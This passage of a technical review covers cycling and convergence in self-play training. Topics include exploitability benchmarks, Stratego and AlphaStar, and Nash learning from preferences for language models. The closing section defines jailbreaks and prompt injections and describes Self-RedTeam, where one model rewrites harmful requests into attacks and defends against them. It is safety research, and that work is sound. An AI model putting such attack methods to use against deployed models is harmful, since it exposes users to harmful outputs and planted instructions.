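where $\rho$ is the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. Once $\rho$ has moved by $\epsilon$ in the favoured direction, moving it further gains nothing. Clipping therefore limits how far one batch can shift the strategy. Like a smaller step, it can slow an outward spiral, but it doesn't pull play inward. PPO usually includes an entropy bonus as well, a reward for spreading probability across actions, which pulls the strategy towards uniform play. As Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information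 Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, note, no general convergence theorem covers PPO with a neural network.

### Hidden games and spurious cycles

Some of the theory still holds for neural networks if the underlying game is simple. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Flokas and Piliouras, 2019) studies hidden zero-sum games, in which each player controls the inputs of a smooth function whose outputs are strategies in an ordinary zero-sum game.

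With two actions, a player's whole network produces just one number, $p$. However many weights there are, the gradient always points in the direction that changes $p$ fastest, either forwards or backwards. In continuous time the weights therefore slide along a single curve, and $p$ shows how far along it they are. This reduces the players' motion to $p$ and $q$ again. For two players with one weight each, as in the first example above, the quantity

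$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} + \frac{1}{q(1-q)}$$

never changes. From $p=0.9$ and $q=0.5$ it stays at 15.1, and the players follow a closed loop, though not quite the same one as under the replicator dynamics. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues extend recurrence to hidden games with more actions, provided that each action's probability has its own weights. Ordinary networks share weights between actions and between situations, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

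Play in a hidden game can also stop at a point that isn't an equilibrium of the underlying game. Suppose the curve player 1's weights follow has a peak at $p = 0.4$. Player 2 exploits the excess of tails by shifting towards heads. Player 1 would now do better by playing more heads, but its weights stop at the peak, where the gradient is zero. Play settles at $p=0.4$ and $q=1$, and player 1 loses 0.2 points per game indefinitely. The training run appears to have converged, even if other weights would have produced $p=0.5$.

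When there is no simple game underneath, even learning rules that remove cycles in the convex-concave case can fail. A small change to $f(x,y)=xy$ is enough:

$$f(x,y) = xy + \varepsilon\left(\tfrac12 y^2 - \tfrac14 y^4\right), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12(x^2+y^2) = \varepsilon\,(y^2-y^4).$$

For small $\varepsilon$, players close to the origin drift outward and players far away drift inward. Both approach a loop of radius about 1.15, which is a limit cycle, unlike the orbits of matching pennies. Both gradients vanish only at the origin, which the loop doesn't pass through. Even the origin isn't a solution, because the maximising player would gain by moving away from $y=0$ in either direction.

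Extragradient and optimistic steps pull play inward, but their pull per unit of time is proportional to the step size, so as the steps shrink, the pull disappears and the cycle remains. More generally, Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2021) prove in *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms* that, with suitably shrinking steps, many standard methods follow the same continuous-time path in the long run. These methods can converge, with probability as close to 1 as one likes, to a cycle that contains no stationary point.

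Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) reported early measurements of rotation in real image-generating networks in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*. They trained generators against discriminators on toy data, handwritten digits and small photographs, then computed how the two networks' joint gradient changes around the point where training ended. In a game like $xy$, the matrix of these changes has purely imaginary eigenvalues, which indicate rotation. The trained networks had eigenvalues with substantial imaginary parts. Training still appeared to settle at a stable point, but this point was typically a saddle of the generator's own loss instead of a minimum, so it was not even a local Nash equilibrium. The generated images were still good. Training can rotate around a point while spiraling in toward it, so these measurements don't show that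 the networks would have kept cycling.

### Exact exploitability in five games

For a game-playing network, exploitability is a more useful measurement than rotation. Computing it exactly means finding the best response to the network's strategy in every situation that can arise. Most earlier studies did this only in tiny games such as Leduc poker, which has 936 distinct situations. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exploitability exactly in five games with between 6 million and 27 million situations, usually in 30 to 90 seconds.

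One of the games is Liar's Dice, with two five-sided dice per player. The others are versions of tic-tac-toe and 3-by-3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Both come in a classical form, where a player who tries an occupied cell must choose again, and an "abrupt" form, where the player loses the turn. Exploitability in all these games runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 a worst-case opponent wins every time.

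The study compared seven algorithms:

| Family | Algorithms | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | PPO, PPG, magnetic mirror descent | Improves the current strategy against itself, with a pull towards uniform play |
| Regularised Nash dynamics | R-NaD | Changes the rewards to pull play towards a reference that moves periodically |
| Fictitious play | NFSP | Trains a best response to the average of past strategies |
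| Double oracle | PSRO | Trains a best response to an equilibrium mixture of past strategies |
| Regret minimisation | ESCHER | Uses networks to estimate the regrets in CFR |

For each algorithm, Rudolph and colleagues drew 50 random combinations of settings, 350 in total. They ran each combination three times in every game, for 10 million steps per run, which made 5,250 runs. To guard against choosing settings that had merely been lucky, they then ran the five best combinations for each algorithm and game ten more times from new random starts, adding 1,750 runs.

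The three policy gradient methods performed about equally well, and no other algorithm beat them in any of the games. NFSP and R-NaD came close to them or matched them in a few cases. ESCHER was not competitive in any game. PSRO did badly in most games. In the four games with hidden moves, its median exploitability across settings was about 0.99 or higher, and its tenth percentile was between 0.72 and 0.80. By comparison, magnetic mirror descent reached roughly 0.14 in classical hidden tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt hidden Hex when Rudolph and colleagues checked their implementation.

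A few PSRO settings did find an exact equilibrium in some runs of classical hidden Hex. In that game the first player has a pure strategy that always wins, so an algorithm built from best responses doesn't have to find the right mixture.

Policy gradients had a reputation for failing in games with hidden information, and entropy bonuses that were too small probably explain much of it. Exploitability was lowest, on average, with entropy coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in seven widely used software libraries range from 0 to 0.01, which suit single-agent tasks. A PPO baseline run with those defaults would have had almost no damping. With a larger coefficient, PPO works much like magnetic mirror descent.

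The other families have drawbacks that are easy to overlook in small games. Fictitious play and double oracle must solve a reinforcement learning problem to obtain each best response, so 10 million steps allow few rounds. Fictitious play is slow even with exact tables. After 512 iterations, its exploitability was still 0.19 in abrupt hidden Hex and 0.29 in abrupt hidden tic-tac-toe, while a version of CFR had reached about 0.001 or less. CFR, however, is hard to adapt to neural networks. Some versions must reweight each game by how likely it was, which makes the training signal very noisy. ESCHER avoids this by choosing actions uniformly at random when it collects data, but as a result it rarely visits the positions that matter in good play.

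Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Four of the five games resemble one another, each rival family has dozens of untested variants, and preliminary runs suggested that every algorithm would keep improving after 10 million steps. In games small enough to store the strategy in a table, a good solver finds strategies around a hundred times less exploitable than the networks'.

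### How strong the pull should be, and towards what

Fan and Farina varied the strength of the pull towards uniform play in three of these games. They tested PPO and their own variant, variance-reduced policy optimisation (VRPO). The strengths below are starting values, which fall during training. The other columns give exact exploitability.

| Initial strength | PPO, hidden Hex | PPO, hidden tic-tac-toe | PPO, Liar's Dice | VRPO, hidden Hex | VRPO, hidden tic-tac-toe | VRPO, Liar's Dice |
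|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.141 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.232 | 0.325 | 0.330 |
| 0.05 | 0.110 | 0.105 | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.140 | 0.127 |
| 0.1 | 0.126 | 0.132 | 0.115 | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.099 |
| 0.2 | 0.226 | 0.179 | 0.182 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.129 |

Exploitability is lowest in the middle of every column. This fits the trade-off between damping and displacement in the tabular theory, but it doesn't prove that the same mechanism is at work, because final exploitability can be high either when the strategy is still cycling or when it has settled at a bad point. Larger updates usually raised exploitability too. When Fan and Farina increased the clipping limit $\epsilon$ from 0.02 to 0.2, exploitability in hidden Hex rose from 0.123 to 0.209 for PPO and from 0.081 to 0.238 for VRPO.

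VRPO reduces a source of noise that doesn't fade as players improve. In most single-agent tasks, the learner becomes less random with training, but at a mixed equilibrium both players keep randomising, so the outcome of a game depends partly on the random choices that follow an action. PPO's usual estimate of an action's advantage includes this noise. VRPO removes most of it by training a network to value every available action and averaging over the later choices. Fan and Farina report exploitability more than 15% lower than that of tuned baselines. However, when each method uses the pull that worked best for it in their sweep, VRPO's lead over the best baseline is about 14% in hidden tic-tac-toe, 9% in hidden Hex and 3% in Liar's Dice.

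A uniform reference has a weakness in games where most actions are bad. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a player chooses a move by walking across a small grid to its square. A player who doesn't arrive within four steps forfeits, which is worse than losing. Nearly all sequences of steps lead to a forfeit, so a strong pull towards uniform movement keeps the player forfeiting. By the time the pull is weak enough for the player to reach a square reliably, it is too weak to keep them mixing, and the strategy ends up almost pure.

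This game is one of a set of benchmarks from Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*. Neither player can see the other walking, so a short calculation converts any walking strategy into probabilities of rock, paper, scissors and forfeit. Calculating a strategy's exact exploitability therefore takes little computing, even though the games are long. Lanier and colleagues also found that starting some training games from recorded midgame positions lowers exploitability for the same amount of computing. But this can shift the equilibrium, because it changes what players should believe about hidden information. To counter this, they include the kind of start each game had in the network's input.

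Maidment and colleagues replaced the uniform reference with a trailing average of the network's own weights. As the player stops forfeiting, the reference does too, so the pull can stay strong throughout training. In the walking game, mean exploitability over 24 runs was 0.28 with this method, compared with 0.37 and 0.50 for two schedules that gradually weaken the pull toward a uniform reference. In plain rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes, where no action is useless, the methods did not differ significantly. Even with the trailing average, the strategy in the walking game kept circling near the equilibrium.

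### Averaging weights

The reference in that experiment is an exponential moving average. After each update, the program moves the averaged weights a small fraction $\tau$ of the way towards the current ones:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\bar\theta + \tau\,\theta.$$

Averaging the weights produces a single network to deploy, but the guarantee from the first section applies to averaged strategies, and averaging weights does not generally average the strategies. In the two-weight example, a player with weights $(2,2)$ or $(-2,-2)$ shows heads 98% of the time, but a player with the average weights, $(0,0)$, shows heads 50% of the time. Even with one weight per player, averaging the weights for $p=0.99$ and $p=0.5$ gives $p=0.91$, whereas averaging the probabilities gives about 0.75.

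A second difference appears in games with several moves. A player using the time average sticks to one past strategy for the whole game, while a network with averaged weights makes a fresh random choice at every move, so it can combine the opening of one plan with the ending of another.

Consecutive checkpoints from the same run are usually much more alike than the pairs above, so a weight average can still land near the centre of a cycle. On $f(x,y)=xy$, where the weights are the strategy, the arithmetic is simple. If the players circle by an angle of $\eta$ per step, their moving average circles at a distance that is smaller by a factor of

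$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\eta^2}}.$$

With $\tau = 0.001$, the average covers roughly the last thousand steps. At $\eta=0.01$, a lap takes 628 steps, and the average is ten times closer to equilibrium than the players are. At $\eta=0.0001$, a lap takes about 63,000 steps, and the average is only 0.5% closer. Averaging helps if its window covers a large part of a lap. It doesn't affect training in either case, so the players keep circling.

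Using the average as a reference does change training. Suppose that each player on $xy$ is pulled towards their own moving average with strength 0.05, and that the average closes 1% of its distance to the player per unit of time. In continuous time, the radius of the rotation then halves about every 14 time units, or a little over two laps. The average follows the players inward more slowly, and both come to rest only at the equilibrium, but there is no such proof for neural networks.

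The experiments mostly favour averaging. In four of Maidment and colleagues' nine games, the averaged network was significantly less exploitable than the current one. The difference was biggest in a walking version of the card game Goofspiel, where exploitability was 0.105 for the averaged network and 0.280 for the current one.

At a much larger scale, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for an online war game in which players see only the area around their own territory. The agent always trained against the current version of itself. In three long runs, they tested the averaged network against the current one in 500 games every thousand iterations. The averaged network was behind for the first few thousand iterations because it still contained the weak early weights. From iteration 4,000 it led at every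 check, by a mean of 65 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 59% of games. At iteration 39,000 its lead was down to 32 points, or about 55% of games.

These results don't establish that the current network was cycling. Averaging also smooths out random error in individual updates, which would help even without a cycle. Straka and colleagues suggest this explanation and another, that the average retains responses to opponents the current network no longer meets, but they don't decide between them. A direct match also measures strength against only one opponent, whereas Maidment and colleagues measured exploitability.

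### Stratego

Stratego is the largest test of damped self-play in a game that rewards bluffing. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than $10^{33}$ possible configurations. DeepNash, which DeepMind presented in 2022, was the first strong program. It used R-NaD, the neural form of the moving-reference method from the previous section. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), DeepNash ranked third among players on the Gravon website and won nearly every match against earlier programs.

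That ranking now looks less impressive. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that most strong players had left Gravon by then. DeepNash won 42 of its 50 counted games there, but its opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. At a demonstration during the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

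Sokota and colleagues built a successor, Ataraxos, and trained it for less than \$8,000. They estimate that DeepNash cost \$3 million to \$4.5 million. Ataraxos learns by playing against itself with ordinary policy gradients. A pull towards random legal moves starts strong and weakens during training, and the updates shrink with it. The theory for magnetic mirror descent requires the same matching of step size to damping. The program's play remained underdeveloped when Sokota and colleagues weakened the pull too slowly. When they weakened it too fast, the program improved quickly at first, then lost its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

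Ataraxos also searches during a game. It guesses the hidden pieces, simulates the continuations of each possible move and makes one more damped update to its strategy before choosing a move. On the rating scale used by Sokota and colleagues, the network alone scores 2,095 and the full search scores 2,218. Without the damping term, which keeps the search close to the network's own strategy, the score falls to 1,733. They attribute this drop to the search adapting too closely to its own network, which it uses to simulate the opponent, and so choosing moves that work badly against anyone else.

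The main evaluation was a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. The series lasted three weeks, and Niemeijer received \$100 per win on top of a fixed fee. According to AtaraxosAI's online archive of the games, *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, he knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he was free to search for its weaknesses. This makes the series a much harder test than DeepNash's anonymous games. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

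In Barrage, a faster variant with 8 pieces per player, Niemeijer had more time to learn. He first played 50 games against the network without search and lost by 21 wins to 26. He then played another 50 against the stronger version with search and lost by 14 wins to 31, despite his experience with the same distribution of opening setups.

All these figures describe results against particular opponents. The article's main text and methods give no exploitability figure for Ataraxos, and the exact calculation that works for hidden tic-tac-toe is far from feasible in Stratego. The series against Niemeijer shows how much weakness one expert could find in 20 games, but an opponent trained for millions of games against the fixed program might find more.

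The published training curves don't show whether Ataraxos was still cycling when training stopped, either. They plot its rating against a fixed reference opponent, which could rise steadily while the program's weaknesses moved from one part of the game to another. In three runs, Sokota and colleagues did compare the current network with a moving average of its weights. The averaged network was at least as strong, and its strength varied less from run to run.

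## Which games produce cycles

Bluffing matters in Stratego because a predictable player is easy to exploit. The recurrence theorem applies to games like this, whose equilibrium requires randomness. Go and chess have no chance or hidden information, so some pure (non-random) strategy guarantees the value of the game. Idealised learners converge when the only equilibrium is pure. Imperfect Go or chess programs can still form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and a learner that trains against them can follow the same cycle.

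### Mixed equilibria and intransitive populations

Whether an equilibrium is mixed depends on the rules of the game. Poker has a mixed equilibrium because opponents can exploit predictable betting, and games of attack and defence can have one for a similar reason. Intransitivity, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, depends on which agents are in the population.

Whether a game's equilibrium is mixed doesn't determine whether a given population of strategies contains a cycle. The equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors is mixed, but in a population of only "always rock" and "always paper", "always paper" wins every time. Go has a pure optimal strategy, but three Go programs might still form a cycle, each exploiting a blind spot in the next. A learner that can choose only among those three programs is in effect playing rock-paper-scissors.

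If a fourth program that beats all three is added, the equilibrium becomes pure. Idealised learners then abandon the other three programs, because they give every strategy some probability from the start. A neural network has no explicit list of strategies, and it usually moves to one close to its current strategy. If the nearest improvement on A is C, the nearest improvement on C is B, and the nearest improvement on B is A, the network can keep cycling through the three without ever finding the fourth.

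### Splitting match results into ratings and cycles

Suppose A beats B in 80% of games, B beats C in 70% and C beats A in 60%. An agent's margin over an opponent is its win rate minus its loss rate, so A's margin over B is 0.6. An agent's rating is the sum of its margins divided by the number of agents. A's rating is $(0.6-0.2)/3$, or about 0.13, while B and C both get about −0.07. The difference between two agents' ratings is the transitive part of the margin between them, and the remainder is the cyclic part.

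| Match | Win rate of first agent | Margin | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 80% | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| B against C | 70% | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
| C against A | 60% | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.4 |

The cyclic part is the same in every row because three agents form only one loop, and it equals the average margin around that loop. This method is called the discrete Helmholtz–Hodge decomposition, and Strang, Abbott and Thomas use it in *The Network HHD* to measure cyclic competition in tournaments. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) applies the same theory to AI agents. The Elo rating gives each agent a single number, and the paper adds further numbers that capture cycles. Elo uses the log-odds of winning instead of margins, but the split is similar.

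A rating can be a poor guide to which agents matter. The equilibrium mixture in this example uses A one third of the time, B one sixth and C one half. C is tied for the lowest rating but gets the most weight because only C beats A. A developer who kept only A, the top-rated agent, would have an agent that loses to C in 60% of games.

The cyclic part can also be large when there is no cycle. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes games in which player 1 narrowly beats players 2 and 3, while player 2 almost always beats player 3. If the win rates are 55%, 55% and 95%, the order is transitive, yet the decomposition gives a cyclic part of 0.3. Elo also ranks player 2 above player 1, because player 2 wins 70% of its games on average and player 1 only 55%. Ratings rely on advantages adding up along a chain, which is a stronger condition than transitivity.

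Bertrand and colleagues propose a disc game, which gives each agent two numbers, $u$ and $v$, and sets the log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ to $u_i v_j - v_i u_j$. If we plot the agents as points $(u,v)$, the game is fully cyclic when the origin lies inside the polygon around them and fully transitive when it lies outside. Any table of log-odds is a sum of disc games, of which at most one is transitive. This method ranks the three players above correctly. Each oscillator in Lechon-Alonso and colleagues' version of the replicator dynamics corresponds to one disc game.

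### Cycles at middling skill

In 2020, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues proposed in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the games people enjoy share a common shape. If height is skill and width is the amount of cycling, the shape is wide in the middle and narrow at the top and bottom. They argue that this is because middling players have many styles that counter one another, whereas there are few ways to play extremely well or to lose to everybody.

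"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that very long cycles exist. In many games, players can use their early moves to signal which strategy they are playing while either side can still win, then follow a prearranged table of who loses to whom. Tic-tac-toe allows 47 such strategies, with any pattern of wins, draws and losses among them. Go has a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Since these strategies lose some games on purpose, the theorem does not show that ordinary training would encounter them.

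Czarnecki and colleagues looked for this shape in nine games. For most of them, they generated about 1,000 agents each by running standard search algorithms at different depths and with different random seeds, and included some agents designed to lose. For StarCraft II, they used agents from DeepMind's AlphaStar project. They then computed the equilibrium mixture of all the agents, put the agents in that mixture into a first cluster, and repeated the procedure on the remaining agents. A cluster's place in the order indicates its agents' skill, and its size indicates how much those agents counter one another. The largest clusters were near the middle of the order in all the real games.

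The measurements cover only these samples of agents, and even tic-tac-toe has more than $10^{567}$ behaviourally distinct pure strategies, so the shape of the full games remains a hypothesis. The choice of search settings can also affect the measured shape, because a cluster can't contain more agents than the sample has at that level. In Go on a 3-by-3 board, some non-trivial clusters remained even among the strongest agents.

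In some games, cycles don't become less common at high skill levels. In Blotto, where players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, the clusters keep growing as skill increases. An unexploitable Blotto player has to randomize over many allocations, so a sample of deterministic agents needs many members to cover the equilibrium. The narrow top is therefore most plausible for games like Go, where one deterministic strategy can be optimal.

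Czarnecki and colleagues also simulated learning from these tables of results. They started with a population of weak agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest with the weakest available agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled in every real game. Above some critical size, the population reached the strongest agents in almost all experiments. No population size was enough in a cyclic disc game, while a single agent was enough in a game that fitted Elo perfectly. The test is harsh because it chooses the weakest successful replacement, and a learner that found much stronger replacements might need a smaller population.

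Human games show a similar pattern. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) analysed more than a billion online games and found that intransitivity was greatest at Elo ratings of roughly 1300 to 1700. Most players also have ratings in this range, so it is hard to tell whether the peak is a property of chess or an effect of having more data there. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a peak at middle ratings in xiangqi (Chinese chess).

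### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II has both sources of cycling, because it combines hidden information with army types that counter one another. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league that kept frozen copies of past agents as opponents. Main agents trained to beat every agent in the league. Main exploiters trained to find weaknesses in the main agents, and league exploiters trained to find strategies that the whole league failed to handle.

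Main agents spent 35% of their games on self-play and 50% against past members of the league, with harder opponents chosen more often. The remaining 15% were against old versions of main agents that the current agent could no longer beat, and against past main exploiters. Playing all past agents equally often, as in fictitious self-play, would waste many games on opponents that almost always lose.

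The team tested each part of this design in a simplified version with one map and one army type. The first comparison varied the opponents and used no exploiters:

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against any past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, harder ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half harder past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

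Pure self-play was only 21 Elo points behind the best mixture, which on the paper's rating scale means the mixture would win about 51% of games between them. But self-play was much more forgetful, which a developer who watched only the rating would have missed. Averaged over training, it lost more often than it won against its toughest past version.

Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Vinyals and colleagues also scored each league's best mixture of agents against the other leagues. On this measure, which is closer to exploitability than Elo is, the same additions raised the score from 6% to 35% and then 62%.

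The full training run lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 agents. Counting only cycles in which every win rate was at least 70%, these agents formed about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, or roughly one in forty of all possible trios. Only about 200 cycles consisted entirely of main agents, though there were fewer such trios. The league's equilibrium mixture gave most of its weight to recent agents, which Vinyals and colleagues take as evidence that the main agents were not cycling.

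This evidence covers only strategies that the league discovered. AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players, but it played those games anonymously, as DeepNash did, so the ratings are weak evidence of how exploitable it was. Finding exploits remained a bottleneck in later work. Huang, Wu and colleagues gave exploiters specific goals in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* to make them better at spotting weaknesses.

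### Preferences between answers as a game

Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. The standard method fits a reward model that gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$ and predicts the probability of preferring $y$ to $y'$ from $r(y)-r(y')$. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as Elo and so can't represent a cycle.

A group can have cyclic preferences even if each member's preferences are consistent, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. Suppose a third of annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. A reward model fitted to these choices gives all three answers the same score.

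Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the score with a model that compares two answers directly. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) defines this preference model as one that estimates the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers one answer to the other. In the resulting game, two language models answer the same prompt, and each one's payoff is the probability that the annotator prefers its answer. The payoffs add up to 1, so subtracting one half from each makes the game zero-sum. Both players have the same options, so a developer can train a single model against itself. At equilibrium, no other model's answers would win more than half of the comparisons against the trained model's answers.

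In practice, the game usually includes a pull towards a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model before preference training. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, write the first player's payoff as

$$J_\beta(\pi,\pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi',\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

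where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that the annotator prefers the answer from $\pi$. This game has a unique equilibrium, at which both players use the same policy. The pull acts as a fixed magnet, with the same trade-off between damping and displacement.

In the Condorcet example without the pull, a model that plays itself under the replicator dynamics circles the equal mixture of A, B and C, and a small lap takes about 65 time units. With a uniform reference and $\beta = 0.05$, its deviation from the equal mixture shrinks about 26-fold in that time. The cycle is slow because preference payoffs differ by at most 1, and here by only a third, so even a weak pull can overcome it. This calculation assumes exact payoffs, tiny steps and a separate probability for each answer.

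### Evidence for cyclic preferences

It is unclear how often real preference data contain cycles that would affect training. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. The proof assumes at least three annotators whose rankings are drawn at random, either uniformly or from a more flexible family called the Luce model. But real annotators' judgements are correlated, since most of them dislike gibberish. And if one answer beat all the others, a cycle among poor answers wouldn't prevent training from converging, just as cycles among weak Go programs don't give Go a mixed equilibrium.

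Some datasets contain cycles because researchers built them in. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) creates cyclic examples from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated answers on several criteria. It changes the criterion between comparisons, for example comparing answers A and B on honesty but B and C on helpfulness. The resulting test sets, with 216 to 363 examples each, show whether a model can represent cycles, but provide little evidence about how often people's overall preferences are cyclic.

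*Beyond Arrow* (2026) shows how easily a choice of criteria can produce cycles. It treats metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters that rank language models. It tests every group of three from six metrics and finds at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark.

Language models' own choices can also be intransitive. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports such choices when language models judge answers from UltraFeedback. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that a model's repeated choices can form cycles when pooled, and explains the choices as a mixture of several consistent rankings. This is the Condorcet paradox, with one model's rankings in place of different voters' rankings. Intransitive choices matter for training because developers increasingly use language models as annotators.

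Another approach is to test whether allowing for cycles improves predictions. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, add a cyclic component to an ordinary reward score, much like the decomposition of match results above. They keep the score separate because a purely cyclic model of fixed size can't always represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle. On RewardBench 2, a test of preference models, accuracy improved by 1.23% with one small base model. The gain is weak evidence that cyclic preferences are common, because the improvement they highlight is on ties, which are not cycles.

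None of these studies measures how often human annotators' majority preferences form a cycle among a model's best answers. Such a cycle would make the equilibrium mixed.

### Which preference methods converge

*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares the guarantees of several methods. The table shows how many updates each method needs to reach a duality gap of $\delta$ in the original game, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors except in the last row.

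| Method | Guarantee covers | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent | Average policy | $1/\delta^2$ |
| SPPO | Average policy | $1/\delta^2$ |
| ONPO | Average policy | $1/\delta$ |
| MPO | Final policy | $1/\delta^2$ |
| EGPO | Final policy | $1/\delta$ |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Final policy | $\log(1/\delta)$, after an initial period |

MPO adapts magnetic mirror descent to language models, and EGPO adapts the extragradient method. Both use KL regularisation, but MPO solves an optimisation subproblem at every update, whereas EGPO needs only one gradient step.

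Chen and colleagues proved the result in the last row, which uses optimistic updates and no pull. Their theorem requires an equilibrium that gives every possible answer a positive probability. This is demanding for language, because every answer, including gibberish, would have to win half of its comparisons against the equilibrium policy. The condition is more plausible when the only possible answers are a short list of good ones.

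Convergence can also be slow, because its rate is proportional to the cube of the smallest probability in the equilibrium. If the equilibrium covers 1,000 answers, the smallest probability is at most one thousandth, and its cube is at most one billionth. The theorem improves exponentially on earlier bounds, but it doesn't guarantee fast convergence for a large language model. Orabona's theorem covers games without such an equilibrium, but convergence in those games may be arbitrarily slow.

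These guarantees assume the preference probabilities are known, but a developer has to learn them from comparisons. Nan and colleagues prove that INPO, a standard iterative method, can need exponentially many samples as $\beta$ shrinks, because it rarely tries answers that are unlikely under the reference model. In their worst case with $\beta = 0.01$, the policy has a 95% chance of still being far from equilibrium after 900 million samples. At $\beta = 0.1$ the same bound rules out almost nothing. Their own method, ENPO, removes the exponential dependence by sampling from opponents that expose poorly explored parts of the game. Its guarantee is for regret in the game with the pull.

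The methods developers run often depart from the theory. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) provably approaches equilibrium if the developer deploys an equal mixture of all the policies from training. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) point out that the practical version keeps a single checkpoint and so lacks this guarantee. They ran it for three iterations on Llama 3.1 8B, and its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%. GPT-4o was also the judge and supplied model answers for training. As with Ataraxos's training curves, a score against one fixed opponent can't rule out cycling, and three iterations are too few to reveal a slow cycle.

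## Training language models as attackers and defenders

In adversarial training, one language model writes attacks and another tries to withstand them, whereas preference training gives two copies of a model the same task. Some attacks are jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to provide help it should refuse. Others are prompt injections, which are instructions that someone plants in an email, web page or file so that a model reading it will act against its user.

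The older approach is to train an attacker against a fixed model, patch the model, and start again. *ACEA* (2026) lists five systems that instead use reinforcement learning to train both sides together. These systems are similar enough to the games in earlier sections that cycling is a reasonable worry, but their designs differ in ways that affect whether it can happen.

### One model in both roles

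*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. Each game starts from a plain request, which may be harmful or harmless. The model first rewrites the request as the attacker, then replies to the rewritten version as the defender, without seeing the original. A separate classifier then judges whether the reply is harmful and whether it is a refusal.

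The defender is rewarded for avoiding harmful replies, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker loses whatever the defender gains, so these main rewards are exactly zero-sum. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything. Both roles also get a reward for correct formatting, and the attacker gets one for preserving the intent of the original request. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 pulls the model towards its state before training.

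Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters for up to 200 steps each and tested them on WildJailbreak, a dataset that includes disguised harmful requests. The largest model gave harmful replies to 74% of these requests before training and 37% after. A similar model trained only on a fixed set of attacks gave harmful replies to 51%. Self-play also kept the attacks more varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks in self-play.

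### Two models with separate aims

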